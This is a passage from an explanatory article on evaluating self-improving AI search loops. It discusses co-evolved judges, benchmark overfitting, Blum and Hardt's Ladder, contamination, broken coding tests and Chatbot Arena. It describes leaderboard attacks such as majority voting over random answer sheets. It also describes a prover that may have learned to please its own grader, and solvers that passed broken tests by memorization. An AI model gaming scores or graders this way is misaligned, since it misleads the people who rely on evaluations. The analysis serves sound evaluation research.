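$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^k < 2 \times 2^k \leq 2B$$

where 2^k is the last checkpoint. With their usual budget of 12,288 evaluations, the last checkpoint comes at 8,192, and all the checkpoints together affect at most 16,383 scores. A checkpoint every 100 evaluations could affect about 750,000, and one after every evaluation about 75 million. Evenly spaced checkpoints make the work grow with the square of the budget, while doubling keeps it proportional to the budget. It also gives the later judges, which should be better, more time to guide the search.

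### Making a reviewer stricter on machine-written papers

The fixed baseline's paper reviewer accepted machine-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. An anchor of human papers can't correct this, because it contains no machine-written papers. When a reviewer loses its place, the system therefore collects the machine-written papers that it had accepted, and the next reviewers earn credit for rejecting them:

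$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{good papers accepted}) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,(\text{bad papers rejected}) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,(\text{collected papers rejected})$$

Each term is a share, and the system uses a cautious estimate of each. A reviewer that accepts 90% of the good papers, rejects 80% of the bad ones and rejects 20% of the collected ones scores 0.70. A harsher reviewer that accepts 70% of the good papers, rejects 90% of the bad ones and rejects 80% of the collected ones wins with 0.775, although its accuracy on the human papers is 80% instead of 85%. A reviewer that rejects everything scores only 0.5.

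The real search produced a similar tradeoff. On 100 held-out human papers, half of which the conference had accepted, the reviewer's accuracy fell from 84% to 80% and its acceptance rate from 42% to 32%. These figures imply that it accepted 31 of the 50 papers the conference had accepted, down from 38, and one of the other 50, down from four. It now accepted 29% to 31% of the new writers' machine-written papers, about the same as its rate for human papers. Equal rates are the right target only if the machine-written papers are as good as the human ones, and nobody checked whether they are.

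### Results on code

The baseline is the same kind of search with a fixed evaluator. On the held-out DeepSWE tasks, the pass rates at three levels of reasoning effort were:

| Effort | Red Queen | Fixed evaluator | GPT-6 Astra with a simple program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 82.1% | 75.0% | 68.8% |
| Medium | 85.7% | 78.6% | 76.8% |
| High | 85.7% | 82.1% | 83.0% |

The abstract leads with the seven-point gap at low effort. But the held-out set has only 28 tasks, so the percentages correspond to 23 tasks solved and 21. The standard error of the gap is

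$$\sqrt{\frac{0.821 \times 0.179 + 0.75 \times 0.25}{28}} \approx 0.11$$

or 11 points, which gives a 95% interval from about −14 to +29 points. Because both coders attempted the same tasks, a paired comparison could be more precise. Even in the best case, where the Red Queen coder solved everything the other did plus two more tasks, two equally good coders would produce a split that one-sided half the time. Confirming a real gap of this size would take about 260 tasks. The gaps at higher effort point the same way, but they come from the same 28 tasks. The search also used 587 million tokens to find its coder, compared with 429 million for the baseline.

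Improvements to the judge probably contributed little to this coder. The system replaced its code reviewer 11 times, but only three of those replacements came before it produced the winning coder. Every reviewer before the last one accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests. The last was noticeably stricter, accepting 20.8% of failing patches and 35.0% of passing ones, but it came after the winning coder. If evolving the coder and reviewer together helped, it was more likely through the code they share. Of the accepted edits that changed code, 83% affected shared code or both roles.

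On Polyglot, the pass rates were 71.7% and 69.9% on 166 held-out tasks, a difference of three tasks with a standard error of about five percentage points. The reduction in token use may be more useful than the higher score. In a blog post about the project, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues say the search used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens than the best earlier method. They think a reviewer can give a second opinion with little compute, since it takes one query by default, while a test requires the coder to work through a whole task.

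### Results on papers and proofs

The largest gains came in paper writing, where there are no tests. Each writer produced 100 papers, and four model reviewers decided whether to accept them:

| Reviewer | Fixed-evaluator writer | Red Queen, similar budget | Red Queen, best found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Earlier Hyperagents reviewer | 12% | 43% | 40% |
| Fixed baseline's reviewer | 64% | 81% | 86% |
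| Red Queen's strict reviewer | 10% | 29% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 38.8% | 40.5% |
| Search tokens | 42.5M | 44.6M | 221.8M |

The best writer needed about five times as many search tokens as the baseline, so 38.8% against 21.8% is the fairer comparison. Chance in the scoring is unlikely to explain this gap. Even if the four verdicts on each paper carried no more information than one, the lead would be about 2.7 standard errors. The gap also remains without the Red Queen's own reviewer, with averages of 42.0% and 25.7%.

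Acceptance rates vary far more between reviewers than between writers, though. One reviewer accepts 5% of the best writer's papers and another accepts 86%, so an average acceptance rate is weak evidence of how good the papers are. It does show that the new writer is better at satisfying several model reviewers, including some it didn't train against.

Proof writing gave a mixed result. Three model graders marked proofs of 20 Olympiad problems out of 7:

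| Prover | Average mark | At least 6 | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by people | 4.07 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Fixed evaluator | 3.73 | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| Red Queen, best all-round | 3.73 | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| Red Queen, best prover | 4.33 | 61.7% | 48.3% |

The all-round program, chosen for its average over both roles, used more tokens than the baseline but did no better. The best prover had the highest average score, but it wrote fewer complete proofs than the hand-built system, and its search used four times as many tokens as the baseline's. Its lead over the hand-built system depends on the grader that evolved with it. With only the other two graders, it averages 4.03, compared with 4.08 for the hand-built system and 3.60 for the baseline.

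That grader gave full marks to 60% of the best prover's proofs, while the other two gave them to 40% and 45%. All three graders gave full marks to 55% of the hand-built system's proofs, so that grader wasn't more lenient with every system. Perhaps the prover had learned to write proofs that its grader scored highly, or perhaps the grader recognised correct proofs that the others missed. The second explanation is possible because the grader had the best accuracy on held-out human grades, but people would have to mark the proofs to settle it.

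### Model panels, short runs and fixed anchors

No person judged any of the generated papers or proofs, which Iacob and colleagues list as a limitation. Using several reviewers protects against the quirks of one, but all four in the main paper comparison ran on the same model, GPT-5.5, with different instructions, so they could share a bias that none of them would reveal. The strict reviewer partly addresses this by correcting one known bias, but only human readers could show whether acceptance by these reviewers means that a paper is good.

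The searches were also few and fairly short. Each method ran once per main task, so the results don't show how much runs vary. In a blog post that predates the DeepSWE experiment, Iacob and colleagues call the results early and say they haven't yet tested at scale their premise that a longer series of stricter judges compounds the gains. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* also calls the work preliminary, but describes a possible way to afford longer runs. Using a cheaper open model for most of the paper-reviewing search cut its cost about 13-fold with similar accuracy, though co-author Nic Lane calls this "a narrow result".

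The DeepSWE search offers some discouraging evidence about longer runs. The full run used 2.9 billion tokens, about five times as many as it took to produce the winning coder. After producing that coder, the search used about half of its editing tokens and found its best code reviewer, but it never found a coder that it rated higher. One run can't settle the question, and the Polyglot and paper searches might behave differently.

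The anchor may itself limit how much the judge can improve. A judge chosen for agreeing with past conference decisions will learn the mistakes in those decisions, and it gets no credit for detecting a quality that didn't affect them. Iacob and colleagues accept this and propose keeping the anchor as a guardrail while adding other goals, as they did with the strict reviewer. But someone has to choose those goals, and the anchor can't be used to check whether they are good ones. The strict reviewer, for example, scores four points worse on the anchor than the reviewer it replaced.

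## Overfitting to the problem set

The top scorer's lead can be pure luck, as the example of twenty equally good variants showed. An improvement loop repeatedly picks a top scorer on the same problems, so the luck can build up.

### The best of many scores

Take 100 variants of a solver that are all equally good, so each would solve 50% of such problems in the long run. They attempt the same 100 problems, and their errors are independent. The standard deviation of a single score is

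$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

or 5 percentage points. The highest of 100 such scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will show about 62.5%. On 1,000 problems the standard deviation falls to 1.6 points, and the winner will show about 54%. On fresh problems it will average 50% again, because it's no better than the others.

| Variants tried | 100 problems | 1,000 problems | 10,000 problems |
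|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57.7% | 52.4% | 50.8% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 54.0% | 51.3% |
| 1,000 | 66.2% | 55.1% | 51.6% |
| 10,000 | 69.3% | 56.1% | 51.9% |

Trying a hundred times as many variants, 10,000 instead of 100, raises the inflation by only about half. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the general rule. If *k* entries are fixed before anyone sees a score, and there are *n* problems, the chance that any of the scores is off by more than ε is at most

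$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives 6.4 points for 100 entries on 1,000 problems, and 8.0 points for 10,000 entries. The error grows slowly with the number of entries k, like √(log k / n).

Real variants also share many of their mistakes, so luck separates their scores less. If the scores of any two variants correlate at ρ, the inflation in the winner's score is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With 100 variants and 100 problems, the winner would score about 59% at a correlation of 0.5 and 54% at 0.9.

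### When each entry uses earlier scores

In an improvement loop, nobody fixes the entries in advance, because each new solver depends on how the earlier ones scored. Blum and Hardt show how much worse this can be with an attack that requires no skill at all. In a contest with hidden answers to yes-or-no questions, the entrant does three things:

1. Submit many sheets of random guesses.
2. Keep the sheets that got at least half the questions right.
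3. Answer each question with the majority vote of the kept sheets.

On these particular questions, the kept sheets are right slightly more than half the time, and voting magnifies a small advantage. If three independent sheets are each right 55% of the time, their majority is right 57.5% of the time. With hundreds of sheets, even an advantage of less than one point adds up. On 4,000 questions, the expected scores are roughly:

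| Random sheets | Best single sheet | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 71.4% |

All these entries would still average 50% on new questions. With k entries and n problems, the error of the majority vote grows like √(k/n), while the error with fixed entries grows like √(log k / n). Going from 100 to 10,000 entries multiplies the first error by 10 and the second by 1.4. Keeping the error steady over that range takes twice as many problems if the entries are fixed, but may take 100 times as many if entrants use the feedback.

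Blum and Hardt ran the attack in a simulated contest with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the public score. The final entry scored far better than chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the rest. They rounded scores to five decimal places, following Kaggle. Rounding this fine doesn't stop the attack, which works as long as the published scores are accurate to about 1/√n, where n is the number of public labels. Here that is 1.6 percentage points.

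Nobody would build a solver this way on purpose, but an agent does much the same thing when it tries a hundred useless tweaks and combines the ones that raised the score.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence is to publish less. Their Ladder algorithm works like this:

```
best = infinity
for each new entry:
    error = share of hidden problems the entry gets wrong
    if error < best - margin:
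        best = error, rounded to a multiple of the margin
    publish best
```

An entrant sees a new number only after beating the old best by the margin. Otherwise the entrant sees the old best again and can't tell how well the new entry did. With a margin of one percentage point, the published error can improve only about 100 times, since it can't go below zero. This limits how many sequences of feedback an entrant could see, and therefore how many different entries the feedback could lead to. The rule for fixed entries can then cover all of them at once.

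A smaller margin gives more precise scores but allows more sequences. The best balance keeps the error of the published best score to about

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

however cleverly the entrants use the feedback. The cost is that the error falls more slowly as the problem set grows. Halving an error that shrinks like n^(−1/2) takes four times as many problems, but halving one that shrinks like n^(−1/3) takes eight times as many.

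Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 entries from a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. The Ladder's ranking was very close to Kaggle's, so hiding small improvements did little harm in a real contest. The replay can't show that hiding them prevents overfitting, because the contest had hardly any overfitting to prevent.

The Ladder can still leak information. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) describes an attack by an entrant who already knows some of the answers. The entrant submits a sheet with those answers deliberately wrong and guesses for the other questions, then resubmits it repeatedly, correcting a few of the known answers each time. From the number of corrections needed to set a new best score, the entrant can tell how good the guesses were. The entrant can repeat this with new sheets and then take a majority vote as before.

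Hardt's remedy is to add random noise to both the comparison and the published score. With n problems, this improves the error to n^(−0.4), so halving it takes about 5.7 times as many problems. He also proves that no leaderboard can do better than n^(−1/3) if its published scores are always close to the measured ones. In his simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n prevented most of the damage. That is 3 percentage points on 10,000 problems and 9.5 on 1,000, which would hide most single improvements.

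*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that a weakness in the Ladder leads to severe overfitting when there are few problems. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of problems needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. Ten cooperating agents, each with its own Ladder, would therefore need ten times as many problems as one agent. A loop can avoid this by having all its agents share one best score.

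### Retests of old benchmarks

Those are worst cases. To find out how much overfitting happened in practice, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, another image benchmark. Researchers had tuned their models on the original tests for almost ten years. Recht and colleagues drew new images from the same sources and repeated the original selection process as closely as they could. All the models did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Four of the ImageNet results were:

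| Model | Original test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (before deep networks) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

A drop like this can have three causes:

$$\text{drop} = \text{overfitting} + \text{harder images} + \text{chance}$$

Chance explains very little of the drop in scores, because a score on 10,000 images is accurate to about one point. Later models lost slightly less than earlier ones. Each extra point on the original test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. If overfitting were the main cause, later models should have lost more, since they were developed after more rounds of tuning on the same test.

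The remaining explanation for the lower scores is that the new images were harder. Recht and colleagues could reproduce the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by using only the easiest images they had collected. The ranking of the models barely changed. It would also have stayed the same if every model had overfitted equally, but that seems unlikely because a method older than AlexNet lost as much accuracy as the newest networks.

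*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compares the public and final rankings of 120 Kaggle contests and finds little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the site's first 15 years, finds that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variance. Kaggle entrants had good reason to be careful, since only the final ranking counted and the site limited how often they could submit.

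In a Higgs boson detection contest with almost 2,000 participants, one team led the public ranking but finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. *MLE-bench* (2024) tests AI agents on past Kaggle contests and compares the agents with the private rankings because entries sometimes overfit the public ones.

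The results for language models are more mixed. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compares scores on GSM8K, the set of school word problems, with scores on GSM1k, a new set that people wrote to match its difficulty. It concludes that some model families, such as Mistral and Phi, had overfitted, while others showed little or no sign of it. These five models show the contrast:

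| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 56.9% | 49.5% | 7.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 54.1% | 46.4% | 7.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 53.8% | 51.6% | 2.2 |
| Xwin-Math 7B | 52.9% | 42.8% | 10.1 |
| CodeLlama 70B Instruct | 49.7% | 47.1% | 2.6 |

The drops differ between models, whereas a drop of the same size for every model could again mean that the new problems are harder. As a result, Llama 2 moves from third to first of the five, and CodeLlama from last to third. The five started within about 7 points of each other, so small differences between the drops were enough to reorder them.

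### Why the rankings survived

Blum and Hardt suggest a reason why reusing a test often does little harm. Researchers who use it only to check whether a new method scores well above the previous best are in effect following the Ladder. They ignore small differences, so they learn little about the quirks of the test.

This fits the history of ImageNet. The contest ran once a year, and the early gains were far larger than chance could explain on a test set of that size.

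The scores fell on the new images for a different reason, which is that the new images were harder. Harder problems lower every model's score, so they needn't change the order. The order is more likely to change when something helps only some of the models. Language models learn from different collections of text, and if one collection includes the test problems, only the models trained on it benefit. That would explain why the order changed in the GSM1k retest but hardly changed in the ImageNet retest.

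### Loops that make thousands of queries

Automated loops often don't meet the condition in Blum and Hardt's explanation. The Quran recitation agent, for example, keeps any change that improves the score, however slightly. At its pace, an agent would make about 5,000 queries in a week.

Suppose a solver gets half of 1,000 problems right, and every edit to it is worthless. Each edit picks 20 problems at random and replaces their results with coin tosses. If a loop keeps only the edits that raise the score, the score will reach about 60% after trying 130 edits and 70% after a little over 500, but the solver will still solve only half of any new problems. Testing 500 unrelated variants and picking the best would give a score of only about 55%.

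A fixed margin would stop most of this. If an edit had to gain more than 10 problems, only about one in 3,000 worthless edits would pass at the start. Blum and Hardt also offer a version of the Ladder that automatically sets the margin to one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the old best. Here that is about three problems, and roughly one in seven worthless edits would pass. A larger margin rejects more worthless edits, but it also rejects real improvements of half a point, which may be most of what a loop finds once the easy gains are gone.

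Many loops use more than the score. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, gives a model the full log of a failed task before each edit. A log contains much more information about a problem than a score, so the error rates above don't cover this kind of feedback.

On the other hand, real edits aren't coin tosses. A better tool for editing files should help with most coding tasks, whether or not they are in the test. The searches described earlier give some idea of how much of a gain is real:

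| Search | Gain on its own benchmark | Gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 24.0 points (50 Polyglot tasks) | 16.5 points (full Polyglot) |
| Huxley–Gödel Machine | 8.2 points (SWE-bench Verified) | 5.3 points (207 related tasks) |

In both cases, roughly two-thirds of the gain carried over, though the estimate is imprecise because the samples are small and the related tasks came from a different benchmark. Both results still suggest that automated search finds real improvements but overstates their size. The ImageNet and Kaggle retests can't show how large the overstatement would be in longer runs, because people rather than automated search made the entries.

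### Problems the solver has seen before

The best way to detect contamination is to compare models' scores on old problems with their scores on new ones that no model could have seen. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) does this with maths competitions, which publish new problems every year. It runs each model four times on each problem, within hours or days of the competition.

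To look for contamination, one study compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school competition. One year's problems may be easier, so the study used human results to adjust for difficulty. For example, if the best 5% of human entrants scored at least 60% in 2024 and at least 50% in 2025, a model that scores 50% on the 2025 problems should score about 60% on the 2024 problems. If it scores 75% on those, the adjustment leaves 15 points unexplained.

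Many models scored higher on AIME 2024 than predicted, often by 10 to 20 points. One early reasoning model, QwQ-Preview-32B, scored about 40 points higher than predicted. The gaps were much smaller for HMMT, a less famous competition whose problems are less likely to appear in training data.

The evidence against any one model is often weak, because a gap of 10 points on AIME is only three problems. Running a model four times doesn't help much, since it attempts the same 30 problems each time. The models also share those problems, so if the 2025 set were unusually hard for AI systems compared with people, they would all look contaminated. Unusual difficulty is a less plausible explanation for a 40-point gap. The comparison can't distinguish models that had memorised the problems from models whose developers had used AIME 2024 to choose between versions.

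New problems can also resemble ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found similar versions of eight AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT 2025 problem. Most were among the easier problems, so the researchers judged that the effect on the results was small. Any problem set also stops being safe once it is public, because later models may train on it. *MathArena* therefore puts a warning on models released after a competition.

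### Tests that reject correct answers

A problem set can contain mistakes that honest solving can't overcome. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, describes what happened to two of the main coding benchmarks. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench, and in February 2026 it argued that the benchmark no longer measured the abilities of the strongest models. It gave three reasons:

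- Some tests reject correct solutions that differ from the reference in an unstated detail, such as the name of a helper function.
- Some tests check for behaviour that the task description never mentions.
- Tasks and solutions have been public for years, so models may have learned them in training.

These problems make each other worse. When a test requires a function name that the problem statement doesn't give, a solver that has memorized the reference solution can supply it, while one that has never seen the solution has little chance of guessing it. A loop that selects solvers using such tests will tend to favour those that have memorized solutions.

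OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. Five months later it audited the public part of that benchmark too, with five software engineers reviewing each suspicious task. It found about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

By then the top score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a solver that passed every sound task and no others would score about 70%, so the top solver must have passed roughly a third of the broken tasks or more. It could have memorized the solutions, guessed the unstated details, or benefited from overly lenient tests. OpenAI hasn't published which tasks it judged to be broken, so outsiders can't check.

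There is other evidence that models memorise coding tasks. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI reported signs of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro when it launched GPT-5.5, and Anthropic reported when it released Claude Opus 4.7 that its screening had flagged some problems in several SWE-bench versions. He also cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two older coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, in which models did better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Differences in difficulty may explain some of these gaps, since common kinds of problem are often easier.

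### Leads too small to support a ranking

Even on a clean problem set, a small lead may not show that one solver is better than another. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models by their average score on six benchmarks. They tested 394 pairs of neighbouring models. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to show that the higher-ranked model was better, even before any allowance for picking the best of several variants.

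The median lead between neighbouring models was 0.17 standard errors, while a convincing lead needs about 1.64. Since the standard error falls with the square root of the number of questions, a typical pair would need roughly 90 times as many questions to reach that threshold. This result applies only to neighbours, which are naturally close on a list of nearly 400 models. Models far apart are much easier to tell apart.

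A developer may also have tested many variants in private and submitted only the best. Yang and Chen use 27 as an example, because Meta tested that many before one release, on a different leaderboard. How much this inflates a lead depends on how similar the variants are. Identical variants add nothing, since they all get the same score. For the levels of similarity that Yang and Chen consider, 27 related variants count as 5 to 19 independent tries:

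| Tries | Lead needed, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 5 independent | 2.3 |
| 19 independent | 2.8 |
| 27 independent | 2.9 |

The relevant similarity is between the variants' overall scores, and it can differ a lot from how often they agree on single questions. In one family of five small Qwen models, the correlation was 0.90 across individual questions but 0.46 for the average of two benchmark scores. The average weights both benchmarks equally, but GSM8K has 1,319 questions and MMLU has 14,042, so GSM8K contributes 91% of the noise. The models agreed less often on GSM8K, which left more room for a lucky winner. However, the 0.46 correlation rises to 0.92 if the analysis treats whole MMLU subjects, rather than single questions, as the units drawn at random.

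One top-ranked model on the Open LLM Leaderboard led by 2.61 standard errors. If the scores of the variants its developer tried had a correlation of at least 0.56, that lead would hold up with 17 variants but not with 27. A lead of 3.01 standard errors on a later version of the leaderboard passed every check with 27 variants. Nobody outside the developer knows how many variants there were or how similar their scores were, so Yang and Chen report how the conclusion changes with each assumption.

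Their calculation also assumes that the developer chose all the variants before seeing any benchmark scores. An improvement loop uses those scores to make its next variants, so the range of 5 to 19 doesn't apply to it, and the inflation could be larger.

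## Rising in the ranking without solving better

A solver can climb a ranking without getting better at the task, even if luck plays no part and no problems have leaked. Sometimes its developers have tuned it to please whoever gives the scores. In other cases, the solver finds and exploits a flaw in the scoring during the test.

The best-documented case of tuning is Chatbot Arena, a public website that started in 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site then fits Bradley–Terry ratings to the votes. Visitors can ask anything, so there is no fixed problem set to memorise, but the site does not check whether the winning answer is correct.

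### Private testing

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers could test many versions of a model anonymously and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025, and academic labs tested none.

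Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models. They started the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in fewer contests than its proprietary rivals.

Choosing the best of many hidden variants inflates the winner's score, but estimates of the effect differ. Singh and colleagues simulated it and report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage of their paper and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena replied that these numbers depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

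The two estimates seem to measure different things. A rating based on 3,000 votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-rated of 50 identical models would be rated about 14 points too high by chance. This error is close to Arena's figure, and fresh votes would remove it. The simulated variants differ in how much voters like them, so part of the simulated gain would remain however many people voted.

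The researchers also tried it on the real site. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of about 20 points, so the gap is ordinary noise, as Arena says. But a developer that is allowed to leave out the lower score still gains four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That gap is a little over two standard errors, so voters may well have preferred the second version.

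### Training on Arena's prompts

Developers also learn from the prompts. A developer that serves its own model receives every prompt sent to that model, while one whose model runs on another company's servers can request only 20% of the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of contests.

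Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also says open models have a share of 40.9%, not the 8.8% the paper implies. That dispute is mostly about which models count as open, since the paper's figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%.

Old prompts are useful because visitors repeat themselves. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7B model on different mixtures of data. They compared each with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as judge:

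| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's headline gain of 112% is the rise from 23.5% to 49.9%, which took the model from clearly worse than Llama to level with it. The lack of improvement on MMLU, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting, is weak evidence for it, because practice at answering chat prompts wouldn't be expected to help much with a multiple-choice exam.

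Arena objects that ArenaHard uses a model judge instead of human votes, so the result is weak evidence about the real site. ArenaHard's ranking correlates at 98.6% with the human one, but that correlation might not hold for a model trained on this kind of prompt. Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that model judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety, so part of the gain could come from style. The experiment shows that Arena data helps a lot on Arena-like prompts when a model is the judge, but the effect on human votes could be smaller.

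### Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which ranked second. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the standard version ranked 32nd when Arena tested it a few days later.

Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests, in which the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena's rules hadn't specifically forbidden customised versions. The name on the leaderboard also included the word "Experimental".

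Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He had also said he'd had almost nothing to do with the company's language models since the first Llama, so he may not have seen this first-hand.

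The fall of 30 places probably exaggerates the difference in quality, since many models on the list have nearly the same score. Voters did like the experimental version. The ranking was misleading mainly because the model people could download was a different one.

### Separating style from content

Arena had a partial correction for style before Llama 4. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add the difference in style between two answers to the Bradley–Terry model. In simplified form, with length as the only style feature, it becomes

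$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z) \qquad z = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

Here β is a model's strength, γ is the effect of length on votes, and σ turns the total into a probability, as in the DPO loss. The fit estimates γ and every model's β together. Suppose γ is 1 and two models are equally strong, but one always writes 600 words and the other 200. Then *z* is 0.5, and the model that writes more wins 62% of the votes. An ordinary fit would put it 87 points ahead, while the corrected fit would rate the two models equal.

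The full version also counts headings, bold text and lists, but length has by far the largest effect. With the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The experimental Llama 4 fell from second place to fifth.

Arena later began controlling for emoji counts and tone as well as formatting. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a model to make fun of them. Controlling for all three lowered Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 in the ranking and raised Claude 3.7.

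The correction can take away too much. An answer to a maths question may be long because it shows the working, and the working may be why it is right. The fit can then attribute to length the votes the answer received for being correct. The correction can also take away too little, since it covers only the features on its list, and a developer can tune for others, such as flattery.

Controlling for style doesn't catch factual errors either. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that answers with factual errors got higher ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. When two answers have the same length and tone, one can still be false, and a voter who doesn't know the subject may not notice.

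### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site's rules as they stood in October 2026, adopts one of them clearly:

| Recommendation | Rule in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Only the developer receives the scores from a private test |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Several allowed, with no published limit |
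| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Give more votes to the most uncertain comparisons | Usually equal chances, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | A public list |

Since September 2025, Arena has tagged privately tested models as "preliminary" after release until they collect enough fresh votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). This guards against lucky scores but not against a version tuned to voters' tastes, because new voters are likely to share those tastes.

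Another rule is aimed at cases like Llama 4. A developer that wants an early score for an unreleased model must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the model if the released model differs from the one tested. The April version of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also let developers choose their public model's standing instructions. The October version no longer mentions this.

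Private tests give the developer data as well as scores, because Arena shares the conversations. In Cohere's experiment, increasing the number of variants from one to three raised its share of the prompts from 5.9% to 19.4%.

A model can also move up when a rival is retired. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in contests, although the site listed only 47 as retired. In their simulation of four models on two kinds of task, one model retired before the mix shifted towards the kind it was better at, and two of its rivals ended up ranked too high. Arena now gives more weight to rarer pairings, but this can't replace the votes missing after a model retires.

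Other changes remove effects unrelated to the answers. Arena discards about 10% of votes because they come from heavily repeated prompts, and it filters out people with abnormal voting patterns. In a new type of contest, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. Arena corrected for both biases in May 2026.

### Is pleasing the voters an improvement?

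Arena argues that only a substantially better model can raise its scores substantially, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is fair for many everyday requests. If someone wants a birthday message or a clearer explanation, an answer they prefer is a better answer for them, and headings and a friendly tone may help make it better.

A vote is less convincing when the voter can't judge the answer. A programmer might choose the longer of two solutions without running either, and later find that it doesn't work. Arena's visitors may also want different things than a model developer's other users do. Singh and colleagues note that software developers are overrepresented among the visitors, and that a set of 33,000 released conversations had dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer.

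To tell real improvement from better presentation, researchers could rewrite both models' answers in the same length and format, without changing the content, and show them to new voters. If the tuned model keeps its lead, its content has improved; if not, the lead came from presentation, which may still have some value. Li and colleagues say they want to run randomised trials of this kind, since their current analysis only measures the correlation between style and votes.

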